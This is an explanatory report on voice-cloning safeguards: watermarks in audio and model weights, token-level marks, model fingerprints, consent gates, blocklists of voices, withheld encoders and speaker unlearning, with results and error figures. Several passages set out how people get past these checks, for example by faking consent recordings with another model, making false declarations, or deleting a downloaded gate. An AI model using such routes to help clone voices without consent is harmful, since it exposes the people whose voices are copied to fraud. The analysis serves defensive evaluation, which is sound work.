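One approach is to train the model on watermarked audio in the hope that its output will carry the mark. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) compared music models trained with and without marked recordings, and found that some inaudible marks noticeably changed the models' output. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that models can also learn to reproduce simple echoes hidden in their training audio. Both studies aimed to detect whether a developer had trained on recordings without permission, but the same effect could label a speech model's output.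 Resemble AI's *resemble-ai/watermark* also claims, without giving figures, that the PerTh watermark persists when people train other speech models on marked audio.

Many speech models learn from codec tokens, so they can't learn a watermark that the codec discards. Epple and colleagues therefore treated a watermark's ability to survive the model's tokenizer as one of the main factors in their study.

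Fine-tuning threatens this approach because a model that learned the mark from examples should gradually stop producing it when trained further on unmarked speech. The music studies don't measure how quickly this would happen in a speech model, but fine-tuning can make learned watermarks in open text models undetectable. A mark strong enough for the model to copy could also make all of its speech sound worse, though how much worse is unclear.

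A second approach changes the vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform in many speech systems. RIWF adjusts some of the vocoder's weights, and HFGw fine-tunes the vocoder until its output carries the watermark. Liu and colleagues compared both with AudioSeal and with their own method, THRIVE, published in October 2026. The table gives the share of watermarked clips detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last row gives scores on PESQ, an automatic measure of how closely marked speech matches the unmarked version. A score of about 4.6 means no measurable difference.

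| | AudioSeal (added afterwards) | RIWF (vocoder weights) | HFGw (vocoder weights) | THRIVE (on dots.tts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 | 98% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Opus, used for internet calls | 0.1% | 2% | 77% | 100% |
| EnCodec | 0.3% | 36% | 3% | 99% |
| Rebuilding by another vocoder | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% | 25% |
| Quality (PESQ) | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

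In this comparison, the two in-weights watermarks reduced quality far more than AudioSeal did and were not reliably more durable. The methods ran on different speech systems, so small gaps mean little, but a drop from 4.4 to 2.4 is large. A company competing on natural-sounding speech would be reluctant to accept it.

A vocoder mark could survive some fine-tuning. It would probably have survived the retraining that produced BanglaBox, because that retraining left Chatterbox's vocoder unchanged. It would be less likely to survive if someone also retrained the vocoder or replaced it with an unmarked one. Liu and colleagues' comparison covers changes to the audio, so it doesn't show whether a mark survives changes to the model.

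### Marking speech through the choice of tokens

Another method comes from text models. In a well-known scheme called KGW, a secret key is used to label part of the model's vocabulary "green", and the model picks green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can count the green tokens, and an unusually high share over a long passage is strong evidence that the text is watermarked.

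Many speech models also generate tokens, but the listener receives only a waveform, which the detector has to convert back into tokens. Some tokens come out different even if nobody has edited the audio. In *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models*, Wu, Milis and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 43% of tokens changed in this round trip with the model SpiritLM. A token usually turned into one that sounded similar, so they treated each group of similar tokens as one. This reduced the mismatch to between 21% and 23%.

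The mark designed by Wu and colleagues is also "distortion-free", which means that the key determines which of the plausible tokens the model picks, but averaged over all possible keys, each token is exactly as likely as it would be without the mark. In principle, this avoids the loss of quality that comes from pushing a model towards worse choices.

Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) extended the idea in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* with a watermark called Redwing. They passed 20 hours of speech through a model's codec and counted how often each token turned into each other token. They then used these counts to assign every token a number, giving similar numbers to tokens that often replace each other.

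The key then assigns a plus or minus sign to each frame in each stream of tokens. The program adds δ × b × g to the model's raw score for each token, where g is the token's number, b is the sign (+1 or −1) and δ sets the strength of the mark, so the model slightly favours tokens with high numbers on a plus and low numbers on a minus. The detector turns the audio back into tokens, gives them a related set of numbers chosen for detection, and checks whether those numbers rise and fall with the signs. If a token has turned into a similar-sounding one, its number barely changes, so most of the evidence survives. The detector's score grows with the square root of the clip's length, so a clip four times as long scores about twice as high.

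Lee and colleagues tested the Redwing watermark on 600 spoken answers from the conversational model Moshi. After eight passes through Moshi's own codec, they detected Redwing in 80.7% of the answers and KGW in 8.3%, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then rebuilt Redwing for two TTS models. After eight passes, they detected it in 84.7% of clips from one model and 99.8% from the other, compared with less than 10% for KGW. They limited Redwing to changing the models' choices no more than KGW did, and it reduced speech quality by about the same amount.

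These results are impressive for a hosted service, but they don't solve the problem of open weights. Redwing only changes how the inference code chooses tokens, so a user can remove it about as easily as Chatterbox's watermark step. If the user leaves it in, fine-tuning probably does little harm to the watermark as long as the codec stays the same, because the watermark isn't stored in the weights. The developer may have to adjust the watermark's strength.

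Publishing the code would also mean publishing the key, since the model needs the key to make the mark. Anyone could then forge the mark as well as detect it. Detection also requires the model's audio encoder, which Mistral withheld from Voxtral. Mistral could run a detector on its own servers, but couldn't give the public one of this kind without also releasing the encoder.

Other teams have looked for features of speech that a codec is less likely to disturb. *DuraMark* (2026) hides the mark in the duration of speech sounds. The mark is easier to detect in longer passages, which is a drawback when a fraudulent call is brief. *AudioNoisePrints* uses correlations in the output of models that use flow matching, such as Voxtral. The method needs no retraining or extra processing and doesn't reduce quality. Among clips without strong distortion, it identified 97% to 98%, slightly fewer than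 AudioSeal.

### Can THRIVE work in an open model?

THRIVE comes closest to combining durability with good sound. Liu and colleagues reasoned that no single place to embed a message survives every way of rebuilding speech, so they built the same 16-bit message into the model in two ways. One path adds a small signal to the model's internal representations of the speech. The other uses small trainable add-ons to some of the model's layers, which keep the message influencing the speech as generation continues. To read the message, one network analyzes the waveform and another analyzes the frequencies, and a third component selects which network's result to use for each bit.

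The team built versions on two open models, Qwen3-TTS and dots.tts. The detector read the watermark in both almost perfectly after MP3 or Opus compression. After another model had rebuilt the speech, it recovered 87.6% of the bits on average, but the results varied widely between models. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality, the dots.tts version scored 4.2 and the Qwen3-TTS version scored 3.6.

Tracing a clip to one of 10,000 users was harder. After common processing, the method picked the right user 93% of the time with Qwen3-TTS and 95% with dots.tts. When another model reconstructed the audio, these figures fell to 39% and 27%. An investigator could use a match from reconstructed audio as a lead, but it would be far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone.

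Liu and colleagues designed THRIVE for a company that runs the model itself, gives each customer a different message and keeps the marking system out of attackers' reach. None of these conditions holds once the weights are public. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same copy, so the mark can't distinguish between them unless the developer makes a separate version for each. THRIVE also leaves the original model's weights frozen and puts the mark in extra components. Without them, the model produces unmarked speech. The unmarked originals of both models in the study were already available to download.

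The experiments test sound quality, message recovery, user tracing and the contribution of each component, but not fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned the base model while keeping the add-ons might accidentally weaken the mark, because Liu and colleagues trained the two to work together. A developer who wants to publish a model with THRIVE would need to test this first and release only the marked version from the start.

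### Fingerprints that identify a stolen model

The fingerprint developed in *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) resembles a watermark, but its purpose is to help a company prove that someone else's speech service runs on the company's model.

The owner first chooses two speakers with similar voices and alters a clip of the first in a way that is hard to hear. Given this clip, the owner's model produces a voice closer to the second speaker, while unrelated models should still imitate the first. The owner can then send the clip to a suspicious service with various sentences and check which speaker the output resembles.

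Across five speech models, the fingerprint worked in 96.4% of queries, and unrelated models gave a false match in 5.8%. It held up well when Yue and colleagues modified the stolen model, with success rates of 93% after light fine-tuning, 86% after heavy compression and 62% after they trained a smaller model to imitate the original. The most damaging combination, heavy compression followed by long retraining on other voices, reduced the rate to 46%. That took more than 200 hours on a data-centre processor, which the team considers comparable to training a model from scratch.

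Yue and colleagues report identifying 99.8% of copied models with 20 queries and a threshold of 14 matches, with false accusations in 4.7% of trials. The false-accusation rate is surprisingly high, because if each query to an unrelated model had an independent 5.8% chance of a false match, 14 matches out of 20 would almost never happen. The errors may cluster in particular models or voices, in which case additional queries would protect an innocent company less than they seem to. The team reports a false-accusation rate of at most 0.5% with 40 queries and a stricter standard.

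A fingerprint like this could help a developer enforce a licence, for example by showing that a paid service runs on a cloning model released only for research. It can't help someone who receives a suspicious call, because the test requires sending clips to the model and comparing the results. The recipient has only the caller's voice, and speech from a fingerprinted model carries no mark.

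## Can software check that a speaker has agreed?

A watermark is useful only after someone has cloned a voice, whereas a consent check prevents the software from copying a voice until the user supplies some evidence that its owner agreed. A reference clip contains no such evidence, so the user has to provide something more. Some services require only a ticked box, while others require a live reading and check that the voice matches. Even the stricter checks can fail against someone who already has another cloning model.

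### Five kinds of check

| Check | What the user does | What it establishes | How a fraudster could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | Declares that they have permission | The user made the claim | Lie |
| Recorded statement | Supplies a recording that states the speaker's consent | A voice said the words | Generate the statement with another model |
| Fresh sentence, read live | Reads newly chosen words into a microphone | The recording is not an old one | Read the words in their own voice, then upload someone else's clip |
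| Voice match | Reads the fresh sentence, which software compares with the reference clip | The reader sounds like the person in the clip | Play a cloned reading |
| Identity check | Gives a payment card or identity document | Who the customer is | Use a stolen identity |

With a checkbox, honest users at least learn the rule, and there is a record of what they claimed. A recorded statement takes more effort to fake, but if the wording never changes, as with the set sentence on OpenAI's platform, a fraudster can prepare a fake in advance. If the software chooses a new sentence for each check, a fraudster can't use an old recording, because the victim won't have been recorded reading that sentence.

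OpenAI and some other providers also use speaker verification to compare the reading with the clip. Verification is less accurate when people change how they speak. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) cites a test of a common verification network on ten female voice actors. At the threshold where false matches and false rejections were equally common, the error rate was 2.6% for recordings in the same speaking style and 25.1% for recordings in different character styles. If an actor reads a consent sentence in her ordinary voice, the software might therefore fail to match it to her recordings as a cartoon character.

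An identity check confirms who the customer is, so it provides no evidence that the speaker agreed. It does give investigators someone to look for, and it works best when added to the other checks. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes such a combination at HeyGen, a company that makes talking videos. HeyGen requires verified consent from the person whose voice it clones and lets that person have the voice removed later. It also moderates what users upload and generate, and adds AudioSeal watermarks.

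### Hugging Face's consent gate

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) introduced a "voice consent gate", which is meant to let the model run only if the speaker has agreed. It came with a working demonstration and code that anyone can copy.

The gate first generates text for the speaker to read. Hugging Face's code does this with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which produces new text for each session. One sentence gives consent and names the cloning model, which is Chatterbox by default. Another, about an everyday topic such as food or the weather, gives the cloning model a wider range of vowels and consonants to learn from.

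The speaker then reads the text into a microphone. Hugging Face recommends against accepting uploaded files, because someone could have edited an earlier recording.

Next, a speech recogniser transcribes the reading, and the program compares the transcript with the text the speaker was meant to read. Hugging Face's code ignores capitalisation and calculates a score by doubling the number of matching words and dividing by the total number of words in both texts. Cloning can start only if the score reaches an adjustable threshold.

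One of Hugging Face's sample texts has 23 words and names an imaginary model called EchoVoice. A perfect reading scores 100%. If the recogniser writes the name as "Echo Voice", the score falls to 94% (2 × 22 / (23 + 24)). A speaker who says "I do not give my consent" and reads everything else correctly scores 96% (2 × 23 / (23 + 25)). At a threshold of 95%, the program would reject the agreement and accept the refusal. This is unlikely to cause much harm, since people who object would not read the text, but it shows that the program compares words without testing what they mean.

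In the last step, the program gives the consent recording to the cloning model as the reference clip. A few seconds of speech are enough for both purposes. The gate needs no voice match because the model copies the same voice that gave consent, but this holds only for the default version. Hugging Face suggests that developers could adapt the code to clone from other recordings that the speaker agrees to. A user could then read the consent sentence and upload a recording of a stranger, unless the developer added a voice match.

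Hugging Face acknowledges that the gate is "not foolproof", because a person could generate the required sentence with another TTS system. It suggests later versions might check where the audio came from, compare speaker embeddings or use data from the moment of recording. Comparing embeddings would help against a user who reads the sentence in their own voice instead of the speaker's, but much less against a clone, because a clone is made to match the speaker.

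Anyone who can fake the consent sentence, though, must already have a model that clones the voice, so the gate withholds little from them. They would gain only if the model behind the gate were better than their own, and it would be copying their clone rather than the original voice.

The gate also records only that the speaker agreed to be cloned, not that they agreed to what the clone will say. In the demonstration, a user who has passed the gate can type any text for the clone to speak. A speaker who wanted to approve only an audiobook would need a narrower consent sentence and a service that enforced it.

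### Consumer Reports' test of six services

Outside testers have found that many commercial services ask for very little evidence that a speaker has agreed. For *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings on six hosted services. Its researchers also asked the companies about their safeguards and reviewed their privacy policies, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

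The table combines the results with prices from NBC Miami.

| Service | What it required | Price of a custom clone | How to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | $5 | Make a false declaration |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free | Make a false declaration |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free | Make a false declaration |
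| Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free | Make a false declaration |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time for the first clone | $1 | Play an old recording into the microphone |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Free | Generate the statement with another tool |

The researchers got past Resemble AI's check, but IT Brew reports that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. Playing a recording through a speaker and capturing it again probably reduced the quality. That makes the rule more useful than it looks, although a user could avoid the loss with software that sends a computer's sound straight to its microphone input. A voice match wouldn't have helped, because the recording was of the employee. Resemble AI would have needed to ask for a new sentence and check the words.

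To exploit Descript's weakness, a user needed a second cloning tool to fake the consent statement. Four of the other five services would have supplied one to a user who made a false declaration. An open-weight model would also work, and its user wouldn't have to declare anything.

Most of the services also knew little about their customers. According to Claburn in The Register, Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Descript had one of the better consent checks, but its identity check was no better than those of the other three, which were among the weakest services.

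The companies that replied defended their safeguards. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a voice CAPTCHA and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, and said it was adding signed information about the origin of its audio files. A spokesperson for Resemble AI told NBC News that the company had "robust safeguards". Resemble AI's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024) had made a stronger claim, "No permission? No voice cloning", six months before Consumer Reports published its findings.

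ElevenLabs' reply and the test result are compatible. The company's guide to voices describes a reading check for professional clones, which it makes by fine-tuning on a customer's recordings. The user has 10 seconds to read a prompt aloud, and the company compares the reading with the uploaded voice. After five failures, the user has to ask staff to verify the voice. Consumer Reports needed only a declaration to make its clone, so this check evidently didn't prevent it.

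The study was small, some companies didn't answer, and it tested only whether the researchers could make a clone without consent, not whether a company would later notice the clone being used for fraud. But one successful attempt shows that a service doesn't require proof of consent. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found the same pattern at a partly different set of companies, many of which asked for only an account, an audio sample and a ticked box.

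Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique spoken consent statement, watermark their audio, collect credit card details, and verify customers' identities, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

### What has changed since the test

Resemble AI has stopped selling synthetic speech, which removes one of the two services that did more than take the user's word.

The evidence on Speechify is mixed. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by UCLA law students, describes a new test. Speechify Studio now showed users a script to read before cloning a voice, but it accepted a pre-recorded clip with different words. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file, and then they still only had to tick a box.

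The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to repeat the message of the fake New Hampshire calls. Speechify also read out a script in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail. The document is not neutral, since it argues for legal action against the company, but anyone with an account could repeat these simple tests.

Speechify's developer documentation, *Voice cloning consent*, describes a much stricter process. Speechify issues a single-use phrase, the speaker reads it aloud, and software checks that the words are correct and the voice matches the sample. The company keeps the recording as evidence and plans to switch off the remaining integrations that skip the check. This process covers the interface that other companies' software uses, but the testers used Speechify's own website, and the check does little to protect speakers if their voices can still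 be cloned by another route without it.

### Alania-2 and the missing impostor

Published error rates for consent checks are rare, but Saygili and colleagues report some for their Turkish cloning model, Alania-2. Their company requires a live check for professional clones, which it makes by fine-tuning. The speaker has 15 minutes to read a sentence drawn at random from about three million combinations. A speech recogniser checks the words, and a verification network compares the voice with the uploaded recordings.

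The team tested the voice match on 13 people who had agreed to take part. At a similarity threshold of 0.45, it wrongly accepted 11 of 2,460 pairs of recordings from different speakers (0.45%). The reported rate of wrongly rejected speakers was 0.5%, but there were only 84 pairs from the same speaker, and 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair, so the figure may be an estimate from a fitted curve. Even if all 84 pairs had passed, the true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%, and 13 speakers are too few to represent a company's range of customers.

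A more serious gap is that the impostors in this test were other people speaking naturally, while a fraudster would be more likely to play a clone of the speaker's voice. If the consent check uses the same similarity measure as the team's cloning tests, a typical instant clone would score 0.56 to 0.67 and pass the 0.45 threshold.

Saygili and colleagues anticipated part of this attack. Their service blocks synthesis of any sentence that a speaker is currently supposed to read, so a customer can't use an instant clone from Alania-2 to unlock a professional one. But the company can't control what an open-weight model generates, and 15 minutes is enough time to produce one sentence with it.

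Instant clones have no live check, although the company plans to add one. It therefore protects its more accurate clones more carefully, but a fraudster on a poor phone line may need only an instant clone. Because the weights are private, customers can't delete the checks that exist.

### How a small error rate affects 10,000 requests

Suppose a hosted service receives 10,000 cloning requests, and 200 of them use someone else's voice without permission. Suppose also that the check wrongly accepts 1% of these and wrongly rejects 3% of honest users (both rates are invented). It would accept 2 impostors (200 × 0.01) and reject the other 198, along with 294 honest users (9,800 × 0.03). About 60% of the 492 people it rejects would be honest.

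The service therefore can't treat a failed check as evidence of fraud, and it has reason to let people try again. If it allowed five independent attempts, almost every honest user would eventually pass, but an impostor's chance of passing would rise from 1% to 4.9%, so about 10 of the 200 would get through instead of 2. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person whose illness has changed their voice will probably fail each time. Manual review is likely to help such users more than extra attempts.

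The example also assumes that impostors read the sentence in their own voices. If 100 of the 200 instead played cloned readings that passed 90% of the time, 91 impostors would get through on the first attempt. To find out how well its check works, a company should therefore test it with clones from the best models available, as well as with recordings of other people.

### Lists of blocked voices

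A provider can protect some people without asking for consent by refusing to clone the voice of anyone on a list. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a list of prominent public figures, intended to prevent misleading content. Such a system can compare the embedding of each new clip with a stored embedding for each listed person and block the clip if it is too similar to any of them.

Every name added to the list creates another chance of a false match. Suppose the list has 500 names, and an honest user's voice has a 0.01% chance of matching each one. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The service would flag about 490 of every 10,000 honest users, compared with one if the list had a single name. The table shows how quickly the chance of a false match grows as names are added.

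| Names on the list | Honest users flagged at 0.01% per name | Honest users flagged at 0.001% per name |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 39% |

Kato's study, which used recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, gives a sense of realistic false-match rates. This is a hard case because trained voices tend to resemble one another and each actor performs in many styles. With a general-purpose English verification network, roughly half the clones of people not on the list matched someone on it. If matches were independent, that would imply a rate of about 0.06% per name, six times the higher rate in the table. With a network trained on Japanese voice actors, between 1.5% and 10% of such clones matched someone on the list, or about 0.001% to 0.009% per name.

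The English network also missed 32% of the clones that one program made of listed actors. This figure matters most for a company searching finished audio for cloned voices, because the network scored synthetic speech as less similar to the actor than real speech. It matters less for a service that checks the uploaded clip, which is usually a real recording. In either case, a stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the people on the list.

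Kato concludes that such systems can help with detection but shouldn't enforce decisions on their own. He recommends human review and an option to give no answer. A service could follow this advice by asking flagged users for a live reading and proof of identity instead of blocking them. That would inconvenience 490 people in the 500-name example, but it wouldn't permanently lock out a customer whose voice resembles a senator's.

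Lists of protected voices work best for a limited number of famous people whose voices are easy to obtain and tempting to misuse. They can't protect ordinary people, such as a student whose cloned voice is used in a call to their grandmother, because a list long enough to include them would flag nearly everyone.

A blocklist published with an open model could also help users clone the voices it is meant to protect. ZONOS2 can clone a voice from a saved embedding, without the original recording. If the blocklist were made with the model's own speaker encoder, it would contain celebrity voice embeddings ready for cloning, and a user could delete the blocking step and keep the embeddings.

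### A gate that its user can open

Hugging Face's demonstration runs on a hosted page, so a visitor has to pass the gate. Its code repeats the word comparison just before cloning instead of relying on the result shown on the page. But anyone who runs their own copy can delete the condition, set the threshold to zero or call the cloning function directly. They can also download Chatterbox on its own, without the gate.

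A host can therefore enforce a consent check only if it controls something the user lacks, such as the model itself, and only on its own customers. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but said it was still worth encouraging American companies to protect consumers better. She seems right, because hosted services are easier to use than downloaded models and have customers who would never install one. Her case would weaken if open models became as easy to use as a website.

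A consent gate could still change what people do even if they can remove it. Someone building an audiobook app may want proof that each narrator agreed but have no time to design a consent process. Hugging Face's code provides one that they can adapt to save the recording. One commenter on the announcement had already added other languages and a different cloning model. Hugging Face doesn't say how many developers have adopted the gate, so we don't know how much it has changed ordinary practice.

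The gate might also make some deception harder. Another commenter described getting suspicious requests from near-strangers for apparently random voice recordings. A person might agree to say a few words for a harmless-sounding project, but would be more likely to ask questions if the words included permission to clone their voice. However, a fraudster would probably choose software without a gate.

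Because users can easily switch off a consent check in downloaded code, a developer can include one by default without shutting out patients who can't read a sentence aloud or researchers who work with old recordings. The exclusion of these groups is a common objection to consent checks.

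## Can the ability to clone be held back or trained out?

A consent check in downloaded code works only while the user leaves it switched on. A developer who wants a safeguard that is harder to remove can leave a component out of the download, or change the weights so that the model copies certain voices badly or not at all. Well-known developers have tried withholding components, with mixed results, while changing the weights is still mostly confined to research papers.

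### Four releases

ByteDance published MegaTTS3 in March 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but without its encoder. The only explanation on the download page is "For security issues". Users could choose from voices that ByteDance had already encoded. Researchers who needed other voices could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and the company promised to add the processed files to its public collection after verifying that the voices were "free from safety issues". It didn't explain what it checked, or whether the speaker had to agree. The notice was still on the page in November 2025.

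Kyutai TTS followed in July 2025. The model bases its voice on a 10-second sample, but Kyutai withheld the ability to use new samples "to prevent abuse". At release, Kyutai supplied hundreds of ready-made voices from speech collections such as Expresso and VCTK, and invited people to donate their own voices or suggest other permissively licensed collections.

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 with voice cloning included. The model can generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers, with each voice copied from a sample. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*, every generated file carried a digital watermark and an audible notice that AI had made it, and Microsoft intended the model only for research.

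Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft removed the TTS code. In the log on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses. In May 2026 the page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, although Microsoft had disabled the online demonstration. Microsoft had also published a smaller real-time speech model in December 2025 and supplied voices for it in nine languages and 11 styles of English.

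Mistral released Voxtral TTS in March 2026. On Mistral's own platform, customers can record a voice and the model will adapt to it from as little as three seconds of audio. The free version has 20 preset voices. vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that anyone who supplies a reference clip will get an error, because the public weights don't include the encoder. Neither Mistral's launch post nor its download page explains the omission.

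Mistral's documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, has listed the model as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and directs developers to its successor, but it still lists the weights. The successor belongs to Voxtral 3, which Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) describes as the first Voxtral generation with no downloadable model. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* announcement also offers the new models for use on a customer's own infrastructure, although the headline of Bartlett's report suggested that they run only on Mistral's servers. Le Recul reports that companies must contact the sales team to run the full system on their own infrastructure. Mistral may not hear what such a customer generates, but it knows who the customer is and can set terms in a contract.

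### Why the preset voices still work

The rest of a model like Voxtral works from the encoder's numbers, not from the recording. The numbers for a voice stay the same whatever sentence the user types, so a developer can calculate them once and publish them. Mistral's download includes a folder of files containing these numbers for a set of voices, alongside the 8-gigabyte weights file. MegaTTS3 needs two files for each voice, a recording and its processed version.

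A model therefore uses its decoder for every sentence but its encoder only when someone adds a voice, so a developer can leave out the encoder and still publish a working product. The two halves of Voxtral's codec mirror each other, so the missing encoder probably has only about 150 million parameters, less than 4% of the whole model.

The other 96% of the model can still imitate voices. Mistral trained Voxtral to speak in whatever voice the encoder's numbers describe, and leaving out the encoder doesn't undo that training. Voxtral differs from Kokoro, which apparently never learned to clone voices.

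### What is a delay worth?

Withholding or withdrawing part of a model delays access to it but doesn't prevent access permanently. Copies of withdrawn files have persisted, and outsiders have restored some missing functions. People then have to find an unofficial version and trust it, which adds some difficulty.

The value of the delay depends on what people would use instead. Suppose 1,000 people a month would use a new model to clone a voice for fraud, and withholding the encoder delays them by six months (both figures are invented). If no other model were good enough, the delay would prevent 6,000 people from attempting fraud. If 95% of them used another open model, it would prevent 300. With Chatterbox, Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS2 all free to download, the lower figure is probably closer for a typical new model. The higher one might apply to a model that was clearly better than its rivals, or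 the first to clone voices well in a particular language.

Delaying the release of voice cloning is more useful if people use the time to prepare for it. A developer could clone the voices of consenting speakers and give the resulting audio to people who build detectors, much as Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. The detectors would then be ready when cloning became widely available.

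The extra difficulty, like refusals in text models, mainly deters people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate. A criminal group that earns money from cloned voices can spend a few days overcoming it.

Timing matters too, because restricting cloning achieves more before a release than after it. ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral withheld cloning before anyone had an official copy that included it. Microsoft removed its code after 11 days of unrestricted downloads, and Zyphra could still test the larger VibeVoice model 14 months later. Removing it was reasonable even so, because newcomers could no longer get a working system directly from Microsoft.

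Honest users bear much of the burden of these restrictions. Under ByteDance's and Kyutai's arrangements, someone who wanted to keep their own voice after an illness would have had to put it in a public collection, where anyone could make it say anything. Mistral's paid platform avoids this, but the patient then depends on a hosted service.

### Teaching a model to forget a voice

Speaker unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer copies particular people's voices but still copies everyone else's. Leaving those people's recordings out of the training data had little effect when Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They trained VoiceBox, a cloning model, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people, then trained it again from scratch without 10 of those speakers. The average similarity between the 10 speakers and their clones fell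 only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model could clone voices it hadn't been trained on.

This result suggests that filtering training data would not protect voices the way it keeps a text model from learning about biological weapons. Removing one person's recordings does almost nothing to protect that person. To protect anyone, a developer would have to remove so much speech that the model never learned to clone at all.

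Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model to ignore the clip when it comes from someone on the list. Without a clip, VoiceBox reads a sentence in a random voice. The team used a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, to generate speech this way. They then trained a second copy, the student, to produce the same speech when given the same sentence and a clip of someone on the list. The teacher's voice kept changing, so the student couldn't learn a single replacement voice. The team wanted this variety because someone could reverse a fixed disguise, such as a change of pitch.

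About a fifth of the training examples came from forgotten speakers. The rest were ordinary cloning examples, which helped the student keep its ability to copy other people. The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = 0.2 × (error on other speakers) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher's speech for forgotten speakers)

After this training, similarity for the 10 forgotten speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, while for other people it fell only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.631. For comparison, real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09. Listeners rated the voices' similarity to the forgotten speakers at 1.28 out of 5, compared with 4.44 before. The method worked about as well on one speaker as on ten. It also worked on a person whose voice was not in the original training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to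 0.186.

However, the method may work less well on other models. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied it to the open model F5-TTS, using the code that Kim and colleagues had released. Similarity for the forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and other people's clones got noticeably worse, dropping from 0.678 to 0.549. Lee and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would have. But the gap from the original results is large enough that a developer shouldn't assume those results will carry over.

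Their own method, TruS, works without any retraining. It first averages the model's internal activity for 30 other speakers to get a typical voice. When a user supplies a clip of someone who has opted out, the program subtracts this average from the model's activity for that clip. It scales the difference to a length of 1, which gives a direction, S, representing what is distinctive about the voice. It then changes the model's activity, X, as follows:

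new X = X − 1.2 × (X · S) × S

The product X · S measures how much of the activity lies in the distinctive direction. Multiplying it by 1 would remove that amount, and multiplying it by 1.2 removes slightly more. The program skips the layers and steps in which the speaker already resembles the average.

TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in F5-TTS's training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten who were not in it. These drops are much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues reported for VoiceBox, but TruS needs only one recording of each blocked speaker. Lee and colleagues also report no loss of quality for other speakers, because TruS does not alter their clips. This assumes that TruS never mistakes them for someone on the list of blocked voices, and such mistakes are a serious problem when the list is long.

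TruS is better suited to a hosted service than to an open model. Its steering happens in the inference code, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it, as *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### From one name to a hundred

Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested how many speakers StyleTTS2, an open model, could be made to forget, using lists of 1, 15 and 100 speakers from its training data. They retrained only the module that generates a numerical description of the voice. In half the training examples, they gave this module a forgotten speaker's clip but trained it to describe another person's voice. One version also penalised descriptions that stayed close to the forgotten voices.

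The table shows the version that best separated forgotten speakers from everyone else at each list size. The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of an ordinary speaker resembles its reference clip more than a clone of a forgotten speaker resembles its own. A score of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means complete separation. The team used a different verification network from Kim and colleagues, so the two sets of similarity scores are not comparable.

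| Speakers on the list | Separation score | Similarity, other speakers | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | About 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | About 3% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5% |

The model forgot a single speaker well, although the speech it generated from that person's clips also became less clear. When it had to forget 100 speakers, it still copied them nearly as well as it copied everyone else, and it copied everyone else less well than before. Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute this to crowding. When many protected voices lie close together in the model's internal map of voices, moving away from one can mean moving towards another.

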